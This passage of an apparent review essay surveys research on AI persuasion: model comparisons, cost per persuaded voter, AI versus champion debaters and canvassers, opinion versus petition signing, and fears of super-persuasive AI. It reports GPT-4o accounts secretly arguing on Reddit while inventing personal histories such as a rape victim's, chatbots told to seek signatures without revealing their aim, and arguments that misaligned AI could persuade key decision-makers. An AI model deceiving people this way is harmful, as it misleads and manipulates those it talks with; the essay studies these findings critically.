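| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| *November 2025* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

The gains for Claude and Grok in August were small enough to be chance, since each figure had a sampling error of more than a point. Both experiments found gains, however, which makes them a little more credible. The drop for OpenAI's models is clearer, since GPT-4.1 lost a quarter of its effect and GPT-5 lost almost half.

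Chen, Kalla and Le average over the two prompts and rank Claude as the most persuasive model family and Grok as the least. But a persuader would use whichever prompt works best for their model, and GPT-5 with the plain prompt was as persuasive as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the information prompt. The prompt that worked best on the models Hackenburg and colleagues tested was nearly the worst choice for GPT-5, so anyone relying on their result would have had to test again.

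Such differences may also explain why earlier comparisons of AI with human persuaders disagreed so much. Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis found that the choice of model, the format of the conversation and the topic together accounted for about 82 percent of the variation between studies. But with only 12 comparisons, a few such factors can fit the data well by chance.

Chen, Kalla and Le used language models to find out what the more persuasive conversations had in common. One model proposed ten strategies from samples of the transcripts, and another rated 4,790 conversations on each strategy. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion. Challenging the participant's arguments was associated with smaller changes of opinion, as was admitting uncertainty and trade-offs. Urging the participant to act, for instance by contacting a state representative, had the strongest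 positive association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain prompt.

Calls to action may not be what persuades people. A chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who has already changed their mind, and more likely to argue with someone who keeps objecting. Chen, Kalla and Le make the same point and call for experiments that assign the strategies at random.

### What a persuaded voter costs

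A chatbot can only persuade people who agree to talk to it, so Chen and colleagues paid for real recruitment and estimated the cost of each persuaded voter. A persuaded voter is someone who supports the policy five weeks later but otherwise would not have. Hedrih's article describes these estimates.

| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
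| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, people recruited with ads on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, the same with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, people recruited on a survey platform | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The third column determines the result. Ads and chatbots both had a lasting effect of about 5 points in the survey, but Chen and colleagues assumed that the ad would keep only 1 percent of its effect in real life and that the chatbot would keep all of it. The 1 percent was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. At the median guess of 14 percent, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far below any of the chatbot figures. If the chatbot's effect were half as large outside the survey, its cost would double to between $96 and $148. Chen and colleagues suspect that the effect would be somewhat smaller, because the people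 they recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the paid survey participants did.

Their calculation puts the cost of the 2025 chatbots at about half that of ads, but this is best read as an upper limit on the chatbots' advantage because the assumptions strongly favour them. The 1 percent figure does have some support, since it matches Hewitt and colleagues' estimate of how much smaller candidate ads' effects are in the field than in surveys. Newer models would also improve the comparison for chatbots, lowering the cost range to roughly $32 to $49 if the advantage over ads on the tuition policy lasted. However, Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinions only right after the conversation.

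Recruitment also limits how many people a chatbot can reach. The survey platform has about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 persuaded voters if every one of them took part. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad that offered a dollar, and 73 of them, slightly less than 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Vector Political's campaign texts led to conversations at a similar rate. At the Meta rate, the chatbot would persuade about 440 of every million people who see the invitation, while the YouTube ad would persuade about 500 of every million who see it. The chatbot's assumed effect on each person who talks to it is a hundred times the ad's effect on each viewer, but so few people start a conversation that the chatbot does no better per person reached.

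## Selecting and coaching the best human persuaders

A campaign can also look for better persuaders instead of better messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Kobi Hackenburg and seven colleagues released in June 2026 and revised in November, shows how much this helps. In its 18,978 text conversations, 295 human persuaders and several AI models tried to change the minds of 6,923 people in Britain.

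Each conversation was about one of ten policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age or returning the Parthenon Marbles. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which typically lasted 14 minutes. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

### A tournament for persuaders

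To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a separate tournament in which 1,154 lay people held 9,475 conversations over four rounds, and kept roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions and eleven continental champions, according to *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, an essay by a former competitive debater. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

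The debaters returned for a second study with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Random lay people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
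| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

Replacing random lay people with champion debaters raised the persuasive effect by 3.6 points, or 77 percent. Coached debaters had about twice the effect of random lay people, but the study's direct estimate of the gain from coaching is 1.0 point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The AI models, which were instructed to rely on facts and evidence, still outperformed the coached debaters by more than 4 points.

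Selection probably explains only a small part of the tournament winners' 2.5-point lead over random lay people. Persuaders' true effects had an estimated standard deviation of only about 0.7 points after adjusting for group. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so even a perfect tournament would have gained only 1.2 points.

The real tournament averaged only about eight conversations per contestant. The study's margins of error suggest that the outcome of a single conversation varies by roughly 18 points, mostly for reasons unrelated to the persuader. An average over eight conversations therefore has a sampling error of about 6 points, nine times the spread the tournament was meant to detect. With that much noise, the expected gain from selection falls below 0.2 points. Giving the survivors of each round more conversations would increase the gain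 somewhat.

The winners had other advantages. They were competing for prizes and had practised through four rounds, though the only feedback they got was whether they had advanced. People who stay to the end of a tournament may also be more motivated than most. Or untested lay people may differ from one another by more than 0.7 points, in which case the best of them would be further above average than that figure implies.

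### How little individual persuaders differ

A standard deviation of 0.7 points is less than a tenth of the elite debaters' average effect. For the campaign ads that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation was about half the average effect, so choosing among competent people improves persuasion proportionally less than choosing among finished ads. One reason may be that a debater can try another argument when one fails, whereas a finished ad stays the same for every viewer.

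The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, well below the AI average. But their statistical model shrinks noisy estimates towards the group's average, which makes a low maximum likely, so this result doesn't prove that no individual could match AI. Without that correction, some persuaders would probably have scored above 14 by luck alone.

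The small spread is better evidence. If coached debaters average 9.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.7, a debater who achieves 14 is about six standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in a billion would score that high. If the true spread is twice as large, about one coached debater in 900 would. In that case, a very large search might find a human as persuasive as AI, but identifying that person would take thousands of conversations per candidate.

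The tested group might also lack the very best human persuaders. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes professional ability from peak human ability, such as Bill Clinton's in face-to-face political conversation. Clinton's talent might not carry over to text chat, in which case the study would miss a kind of persuasion that matters.

Earlier contests between AI and skilled debaters were much closer. In the Oxford-style debates evaluated in *This House Debates AI* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced debaters. It won 51.2 percent of its debates and ranked sixth of 21 on average score. Raters considered it clearer and more confident than the humans but no more convincing. The improvement between the studies is hard to measure because Llama is much older than most of the models that beat the champions, and its raters judged other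 people's debates instead of taking part.

### AI at human speed

AI can write a long, detailed reply in seconds, much faster than a human can type one. To find out how much this matters, the researchers held some of the AI models to the debaters' pace and length, about 92 seconds per reply and 51 words per message. Language models are bad at writing to an exact length, so the researchers adjusted the target daily to bring the overall average to 51 words. If a model had averaged 61 words halfway through, for example, its target for the second half would be 41.

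The limits removed AI's entire advantage over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of checkable claims in an average AI conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

Participants' ratings of their partner support the same explanation. The limits reduced the perceived strength of the AI's arguments and the amount people felt they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Ratings of how well the partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much, and the AI seemed more human. Across the groups of humans and AI models, the number of claims predicted about 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjustment for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between humans and AI.

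This suggests that AI won by delivering more information rather than by choosing better words. At equal length and speed, its wording was about as effective as that of coached champions, though the interval allows for an AI advantage of about a point.

The limits changed several things together, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of information. A 51-word message has less room to answer an objection or connect one argument to the next, and a partner who takes a minute and a half to reply may lose the reader's attention. The relationship between claims and persuasion also comes from comparing whole groups that differed in other ways.

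Giving an audience more information does not always persuade it. In an earlier debate, in 2019, IBM's Project Debater, a system built specifically for debating, argued for subsidizing preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former world finalist. The debater's essay reports that 58 percent of the audience thought the AI had taught them more, compared with 20 percent for Natarajan, but support for the AI's side fell from 79 to 62 percent. This was a single debate, and the AI's side had little room to gain. Natarajan used fewer facts but, according to the essay, framed and organized them much better.

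If the number of claims does drive persuasion, each extra claim adds less than the one before. In the study, persuasion best fit the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. Adding another 4 would take more than a hundred claims in one conversation, which few people would read.

Some of the humans' disadvantage came from the rules of the experiment. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of tested answers could deliver much more information per minute. According to the essay, how humans compare with AI depends on whether a fair comparison means equal time or equal speed and length. Equal time matters more to a campaign, which wants the largest total effect, while equal speed and length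 better show whether AI has discovered unusually persuasive language.

Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), considers it good news for human reasonableness that facts persuade people. The finding is less encouraging because the facts were not always reliable. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate, and nobody can check 37 claims during a 14-minute chat.

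### Professional canvassers and a charity appeal

Debaters learn to impress judges, which may not be the best training for changing a stranger's mind. The researchers therefore hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers received the issues a week in advance and were paid £140 an hour, plus a chance at the prizes. They moved opinion by 6.9 points, about as much as the tournament winners, and AI beat them by 5.9 points (interval 4.3 to 7.5). However, their experience came from speaking to people, and on a doorstep they can use their voice, their facial expressions and the listener's discomfort at saying no.

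A final experiment tested the canvassers on fundraising, their usual work. Their firm, AppcoUK, had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistently persuasive model in the earlier studies. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told Claude to focus on concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

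The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and Claude increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. AI's lead was smaller in the June version of the study, where the figures were 6.4 and 17.2 pence. In the June analysis, AI increased both the share of people who donated and the average gift among those who did.

Participants also rated Claude higher on every technique the researchers asked about, including emotional appeal and getting them to plan a donation, although its instructions covered only one of them. These ratings may partly reflect a general liking for the partner who had persuaded them, so they are weak evidence about which techniques worked.

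Linch objects that the study overstates this result because the donations were fractions of a pound. The firm's own record supports the objection, since its campaign for Save the Children raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Giving away part of a bonus that arrived minutes ago is much easier than giving £36.50 of one's own money, and the persuader who is best at getting people to give from a bonus may not be best at raising these larger donations.

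### After the conversation ends

In September 2026, the researchers asked the participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the first two studies and five months after the third. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, a loss of about 85 percent. The human persuaders' effects also shrank substantially. AI's lasting advantage over the best humans can therefore hardly be more than a point or two. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but selective reporting is unlikely to explain its results, because they make the headline finding look less impressive.

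The participants were also unusually available, since they earned about £12 an hour and had agreed to a conversation before they knew the subject or who they would talk to. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. The low response to chatbot invitations on Facebook supports this. Opinions on the ten policy questions may also have been easier to shift than a choice between candidates.

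In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's advantage in experiments has not carried over to the real world, where there is no evidence of it. Linch rates current AI's persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, giving more weight to its modest visible impact than to experiments. Linch's definition of persuasion is much broader than changing someone's mind in a chat, and includes building relationships and shaping what whole groups believe.

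The lack of visible impact is weaker evidence than it may seem. Experiments with tens of thousands of Facebook users could not clearly detect the effect of political ads that campaigns spend heavily on, so AI could be winning some votes without anyone noticing. Linch also describes a test outside the laboratory, in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o argue on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to dispute their opinions. It reached about the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters put the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile.

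The forum's users at least came looking for an argument, and nobody paid them to read the replies. But the AI accounts invented personal histories, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, so some of their success may have come from these lies.

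## Whether the message that wins a test also changes behaviour

Nearly all the contests between AI and human persuaders measured opinions. Campaigns and charities usually want votes, signatures or money, so these results help them only if the messages that change opinions most also tend to change behaviour most.

### What a weak proxy costs

In the earlier example, the true effects of a hundred messages average 1 point with a standard deviation of 0.5. If these are effects on behaviour, a perfect test of behaviour would find a message with an effect of 2.25 points on average, 1.25 points more than a typical message.

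Suppose instead that the tester can measure only opinions, again without error, and that the messages' effects on opinion and behaviour have a correlation of 0.3. The winner's effect on opinion is still 2.51 standard deviations above average, but its expected lead on behaviour is only 0.3 × 2.51, or 0.75 standard deviations, which is 0.38 points. The winning message is then worth 1.38 points, and the gain from testing is 30 percent of what it would be if the tester could measure behaviour directly.

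Testing more messages hardly makes up for this. With a thousand candidates, the gain rises to 0.49 points, and reaching 1.25 would take more than a quadrillion. Picking the best of three messages by their effect on behaviour would gain 0.42 points, slightly more than picking the best of a hundred by their effect on opinion. Real tests of behaviour are expensive and noisy, so an opinion test may still be better value, but that depends heavily on the correlation.

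### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured opinion and behaviour in the same experiments. Its two studies, in September 2025 and March 2026, included 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. Each participant discussed one of eight real petitions with a leading AI model. The petitions' subjects included proportional representation, facial recognition and the suffering of mother pigs.

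Participants rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale, chatted with the model for about seven minutes, and rated it again. The model had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A control group chatted about a neutral subject such as recycling. Everyone could then sign by going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. People who gave up partway did not count as signing.

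The conversations raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The second study used newer models and prompts designed to produce action, but the prompts can't explain the whole increase, because the effect of the one prompt used in both studies also rose, from about 12 points to 16.2. That rise must come from the change of models, petitions or participants.

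Signing a petition is free and takes a minute, and the evidence is weaker for actions that take more effort. In the first study, participants could raise money for the organization by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, but this effect was not statistically significant when the analysis excluded the petition on child poverty.

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. The first study tested 15 versions, combining five models with three kinds of prompt. The second compared eight persuasion strategies.

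| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Responses analysed | 8,000 | 9,950 |
| Versions compared | 15 | 8 |
| Correlation between effects on support and on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 95% interval for that correlation | −0.47 to 0.55 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Correlation of learning with effect on support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Correlation of learning with effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

"Learning" is how much participants said the conversation had taught them. The intervals in the fourth row come from the standard formula for a correlation, with the number of versions as the sample size.

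Those intervals are wide because each version of the chatbot is a single data point, however many people talked to it. With only eight data points, a correlation can easily look strong or weak by chance. The 15 versions in the first study also reuse the same five models and three kinds of prompt, so they provide less information than 15 unrelated versions would. Measurement noise also pulls the correlation towards zero. Each version in the first study had only about 430 participants, so the sampling error on its signing rate is around 2 percentage points, probably about as large as the true differences between versions.

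The data are therefore consistent with a message's effect on opinion not predicting its effect on signing at all, and also with a correlation of 0.5, which would preserve half the gain from testing. Tappin and Hewitt's best guess for public health messages was also 0.5. Hackenburg and colleagues are accurate when they report "no evidence of a correlation", but 15 and 8 data points are too few to establish their stronger statement that the two effects "are uncorrelated".

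### Facts change minds, but other tactics get signatures

The results for the information strategy are better evidence that effects on opinion and behaviour differ, because they compare large groups of people directly. This strategy had worked best in the earlier chatbot experiments. In the first study, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen persuasion prompts. But it raised signing by about 12 points, no more than the random prompts, which raised it by about 13.

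In the second study, the information strategy was again among the best at changing opinions, but it had the smallest effect of the eight on signing:

| Strategy | Effect on signing, in points |
|---|---|
| Combined (the model can use any of the others) | 23.7 |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for gradually larger commitments | 20.6 |
| Average of all eight | 19.7 |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

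Someone who chose the information strategy because it did well on opinion would have won fewer signatures than someone who picked a strategy at random. The strategies varied by more than chance would explain (p = 0.002), but about a third of the variation was probably noise, so the true gap between the best and the worst is likely nearer 5 points than the observed 7.5.

An opinion test would also have exaggerated the gain from searching for the best strategy. The best strategy for raising support was about two thirds better than the average one, while the best for winning signatures was only 20 percent better, and some of that smaller lead was luck. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuader who wants signatures may gain more from getting people into a conversation than from refining what the chatbot says in it.

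They explain the split with a distinction that political scientists draw between persuasion and mobilization. An opponent of a petition can move from 2 to 4 on the scale, a large change of opinion, and still not want to sign. A supporter who starts at 7 has no room to move but may sign once a chatbot asks and helps them decide to do it now. Consistent with this account, the conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition and increased signing mostly among people who did. A further check suggested that supporters' lack of room on the scale did not explain the difference.

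This analysis was exploratory, and because the control group never discussed the petition, part of the increase in signing may come just from thinking about the cause for seven minutes. But the distinction is plausible, and it affects which test a campaign should use. A campaign that wants to convert opponents should measure how much their opinions change. If it wants supporters to donate or turn out, an opinion survey may miss most of the effect.

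### Evidence that test results do carry over

Hewitt and colleagues defend their assumption of proportional shrinkage partly by citing two older reviews that found good agreement between cheap tests and more realistic ones.

O'Keefe's review compared attitudes, intentions and behaviour across 22 kinds of message variation. Intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour, so testers should ask people both whether they agree with a petition and whether they will sign it.

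If a message variation adds almost nothing on average to either attitudes or behaviour, its average effects on the two will match. That match doesn't show that a survey can pick the best of ten particular messages. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 30 meta-analyses of such variations and concluded that the effect of any one of them varies considerably from one application to another.

For the other review, *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* (2015), Coppock and Green searched for experiments carried out both in a laboratory and in the field, and narrowed about 80 articles to 12 close pairs. Across 21 effects, the rank correlation between laboratory and field results was 0.73. One study had measured many outcomes, and counting all of them instead of one lowered the correlation to 0.56. Coppock and Green also estimated that the ordinary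 correlation would be 0.80 without sampling error, but a later *Errata* corrects this estimate to 0.73.

Gregory Mitchell found a similar result in a broader review described in The Psychologist, with a correlation of 0.71 across 217 comparisons between the laboratory and real life. Agreement was much better in some branches of psychology than in others, and effects often differed greatly in size between the two settings.

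These correlations are much higher than those in the petition studies, but they measure how well laboratory results match field results. Most of the 12 pairs come from economics, and many measured behaviour in both places. One pair, for instance, tested whether competition makes people try harder, and measured effort both in computer mazes in the laboratory and in footraces in a playground. The petition studies instead compared a rating with an action in the same setting. Laboratory results can therefore predict field results well even when opinions predict actions poorly.

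The experiments in the 12 pairs also differed from one another far more than rival versions of a message do. It is easier to rank a bribery experiment against a charity appeal than to rank two ads for the same candidate. If the correlation is 0.73 across such varied treatments, and the messages in a typical test have only a quarter of their spread, the correlation among those messages drops to about 0.26, assuming the mismatch between laboratory and field stays the same size. This assumption is pessimistic, because the effects of similar messages probably shrink by similar amounts between the laboratory and the field, but a campaign should not expect a correlation of 0.73 among its own five ads.

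Coppock and Green also warn about selective reporting. In a made-up example with eight pairs of experiments, the true correlation is 0.14, and leaving out two pairs raises it to 0.76.

The disagreement with O'Keefe is more direct, since that review did compare attitudes with behaviour. Some of it may be chance, because the petition correlations are imprecise. But the information strategy's poor performance is hard to attribute to chance. It most likely did poorly because signing depended on mobilizing people who already agreed. When people don't act because they disagree, opinions probably track behaviour better. Ad tests like Swayable's are fairly well suited to this case, because they ask how likely people are to vote for the candidate, which is closer to an intention than to an opinion on an issue. They are less informative about which ad will raise turnout or donations.

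### Published results and complete records

Campaigns that cannot afford their own tests often borrow techniques that worked in published research. Even when the research measured real behaviour, the published effect can be far too large. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, showed this for nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a reworded letter or a reminder. They assembled 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, which are government teams that test such changes on the public.

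| | Average effect, in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in academic journals | 8.7 | 33.4% |
| Nudge units' trials | 1.4 | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70 percent of the difference, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Small samples made this bias worse, because only a large estimate reaches statistical significance in a small trial. This is another case of the winner's curse, caused here by how journals select results to publish. Most of the remaining difference arises because the academic and government trials tested nudges on different topics and with different techniques.

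The nudge units' average of 1.4 percentage points is still a clear effect, and worthwhile when the only change is rewording a letter. But a government that expected 8.7 points would be disappointed even if it copied the technique perfectly.

### Whether winners keep their lead

The six-month retests of policy ads that Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed are fairly good evidence that a message can still work when a campaign shows it to new people months later. They provide little evidence about how long each viewer stays persuaded.

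How long a message's effect lasts varies widely. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* collects examples from earlier research. In one, a news story in favour of regulating hog farms raised support by 24.1 points compared with a story against it, and the difference was 25.2 points three weeks later. In another, videos of uncivil political debate reduced trust in politics by 0.44 standard deviations compared with civil ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant about a month later. Perhaps few participants heard anything more about hog farms in the meantime, while most kept encountering political arguments.

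If messages fade at different rates, a survey taken right after viewing can pick the wrong one. Suppose ad A moves opinion by 3 points and loses half its effect every week, while ad B moves it by 2 points and loses half every two weeks. A wins the test, but B overtakes it after about eight days. After three weeks, B's effect is 0.7 points and A's is 0.4. The campaign would do better to run A in the last week before the election and B before that, but it couldn't learn this from the immediate survey alone.

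*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people for up to ten weeks. Some received one persuasive message and others received three, spaced two days or a week apart. Three messages initially persuaded people no more than one did, but a week later 83 percent of the effect remained, compared with 32 percent after a single message. By eight weeks the difference had gone, and 6 to 8 percent of people remained persuaded. Which treatment looks better therefore depends on when researchers measure persuasion. In the chatbot experiments, a conversation's advantage over a short text had also nearly disappeared after a month.

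Hewitt and colleagues note that there is little evidence on whether the effects of some ads fade faster than others. A campaign could find out by interviewing its test subjects again a week later, but the effects would be smaller by then and harder to measure. If only 32 percent of each effect remained, the campaign would need about ten times as many people to tell the ads apart equally well, and more to make up for those who don't answer the second survey.

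## What these gains imply for fears of highly optimized arguments

Some people fear that enough optimization, especially by AI, could produce arguments that convince almost anyone of almost anything. Such persuasion would be far stronger than anything campaigns or charities have measured. The small gains from message testing are much stronger evidence against some versions of this fear than against others.

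### Where the fear comes from

Fear of highly optimized arguments predates chatbots. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first published in 2013, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding the case obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander got out of this cycle by reading other cranks. Some were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so at most one of them could be right.

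Alexander decided to trust the professors on ancient history and ignore arguments against them, however good they sounded. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true. Alexander thinks a skilled talker could argue people without much education into anything, and that they sensibly protect themselves by refusing to believe whatever sounds weird. But people who protect themselves this way will never discover that a basic and widely held belief is wrong.

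In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) applied the worry to AI. Campaigns already use A/B tests to shape their propaganda, and Kokotajlo imagined better versions of such analysis guiding much more of what people read. Some persuasion strategies may work only in one exact form on one kind of person. No human has enough conversations to find that form, but software that learns from millions of conversations might. Kokotajlo still expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve, and thought AI propaganda was unlikely to drive the world insane. Kokotajlo considered a moderate decline in society's ability to notice and solve problems more likely.

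Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that short exchanges with strangers rarely change people's behavior in important ways. Barnes worried more about AI companions, which could spend as many hours with each user as a friend does, because friends and partners probably influence people much more than ads do. But Barnes guessed that the danger was about a tenth as large as that of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

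In October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", according to the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman warned that if the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from those conversations, it might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less worried because he had found as a professor that people are pretty hard to persuade.

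Other recent versions of this fear don't depend on an irresistible argument either. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have excellent reasons to trust a very capable AI and may fail to notice when something it tells them is off. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that an AI might need to persuade only a few people, such as the head of an AI company.

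### Why sceptics expect people to resist

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much less gullible than these fears suggest. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that communication lasts only if senders and receivers both benefit from it on average, because receivers who were usually misled would evolve to stop listening. Humans rely on what others tell them far more than other apes do, so he concludes that they must be fairly good at telling good information from bad, an ability he calls "open vigilance".

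According to Mercier, good arguments change minds more dramatically than anything else. In laboratory studies, people who confidently give wrong answers to trick questions in logic change their minds quite easily when someone shows them why the right answer is right. Mercier thinks that outside the laboratory, people reject true information more often than they accept false information. Those who refuse vaccines or believe that an election was stolen have usually heard the accurate version too.

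The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that these abilities evolved before there were marketing experts. Mercier replied with a comparison to food. Cheap calories are everywhere, yet even overweight people eat only about 10 percent more than they need. The comparison is not entirely comforting, since a small daily error adds up over the years.

In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) apply the sceptical view to generative AI. They argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and anyone who wants it can already find plenty. In their view, better-made falsehoods would change little because most people get their news from mainstream outlets and rarely see them. AI may also improve reliable news. To favour misinformation overall, it would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content. They acknowledge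 that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that the 2024 elections supported this view, because the predicted flood of effective AI deception did not arrive. They cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false and err more by doubting true news than by believing false news. They also doubt that repetition gradually overcomes people's resistance to a claim. People do tend to believe claims they have heard before, but the effect disappears when they distrust the source. Repeated exposure to Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less.

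Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI caused no catastrophe in 2024, but warn against mistaking this for stability. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Earlier experiments had shown that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, which fits Mercier's view that good arguments work, but Costello and colleagues found that chatbots can also talk people into them.

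Mercier's logic problems and Alexander's pseudohistory suggest that vigilance fails when readers can't check an argument themselves. A reader can check every step of a short proof, but checking Velikovsky takes years of study, so a reader without that background can judge only whether his argument seems good.

### Do small gains rule out irresistible arguments?

The results of message testing suggest a reassuring inference:

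1. Campaigns, advertisers and AI developers have searched hard for persuasive messages.
2. The best messages they found were only slightly more persuasive than ordinary ones, in absolute terms.
3. Gains grow slowly as the search gets larger.
4. Therefore, even extreme optimization will not produce irresistible arguments.

This claim is probably right about 30-second ads for a Senate candidate, but it is much weaker when applied to every possible argument on every subject.

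Persuaders have spent heavily on searching for better messages, but they have compared only a few similar videos or a dozen or so chatbot replies at a time. A 200-word text with two reasonable wordings at each of 20 places has about a million possible versions, though most of them would be about equally persuasive.

A sceptic can answer that preachers, lawyers, salespeople and cranks have been searching for persuasive arguments for thousands of years and copying whatever worked. None of them found words that convince everyone, which is some evidence that no such words exist. Kokotajlo would reply that these persuaders learned from slow and noisy feedback, while software can learn continuously from a whole population. That is a reason to expect AI to find better arguments than they did, but it doesn't show how much better the best possible arguments are.

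How small the gains are depends partly on the audience. Voters in a general election have a party label to guide them, and they hear from both sides for months. Someone reading alone about an unfamiliar question has neither protection. There is some evidence that familiarity matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported in the June version of their debating study, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, that AI beat human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more. The gap is modest, but the study covered public questions that most British adults had already thought about, such as the future of the monarchy.

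Quiz questions come closer to the case of the lone reader. A forum post titled *AI makes it much easier for Billionaires to gaslight you* reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which people took an online quiz with a reward for right answers. Either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a financial incentive tried to steer them towards an answer. Claude was more persuasive than the humans whether the answer was right or wrong. People's scores rose when it argued for right answers and fell when it argued for wrong ones, despite the reward. But changing someone's answer on a quiz is much easier than changing a belief they care about.

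Nearly all the tests also used short messages or brief conversations, while a book like Velikovsky's can build a case over hundreds of pages. If an argument has ten steps, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has only about a 60 percent chance of being right. But a reader who finds each step plausible may accept the conclusion with almost complete confidence. Length also gives readers more chances to notice a mistake or lose interest, so it is hard to say whether very long arguments would persuade better overall.

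Mathematically, the gain from picking the best of many messages grows slowly if their effects all come from the same bell curve. Website tests suggest that some kinds of change produce extreme effects more often than a bell curve implies. More importantly, AI's largest improvements came more from a new format than from selecting the best message. With commercial models, switching from a written text to a conversation added several times as much immediate persuasion as choosing the best of many replies, and AI's lead over coached debaters depended on its speed and message length. No one could have predicted the benefit of fast, information-heavy conversation by extrapolating from ad tests, and the next format may be just as hard to foresee.

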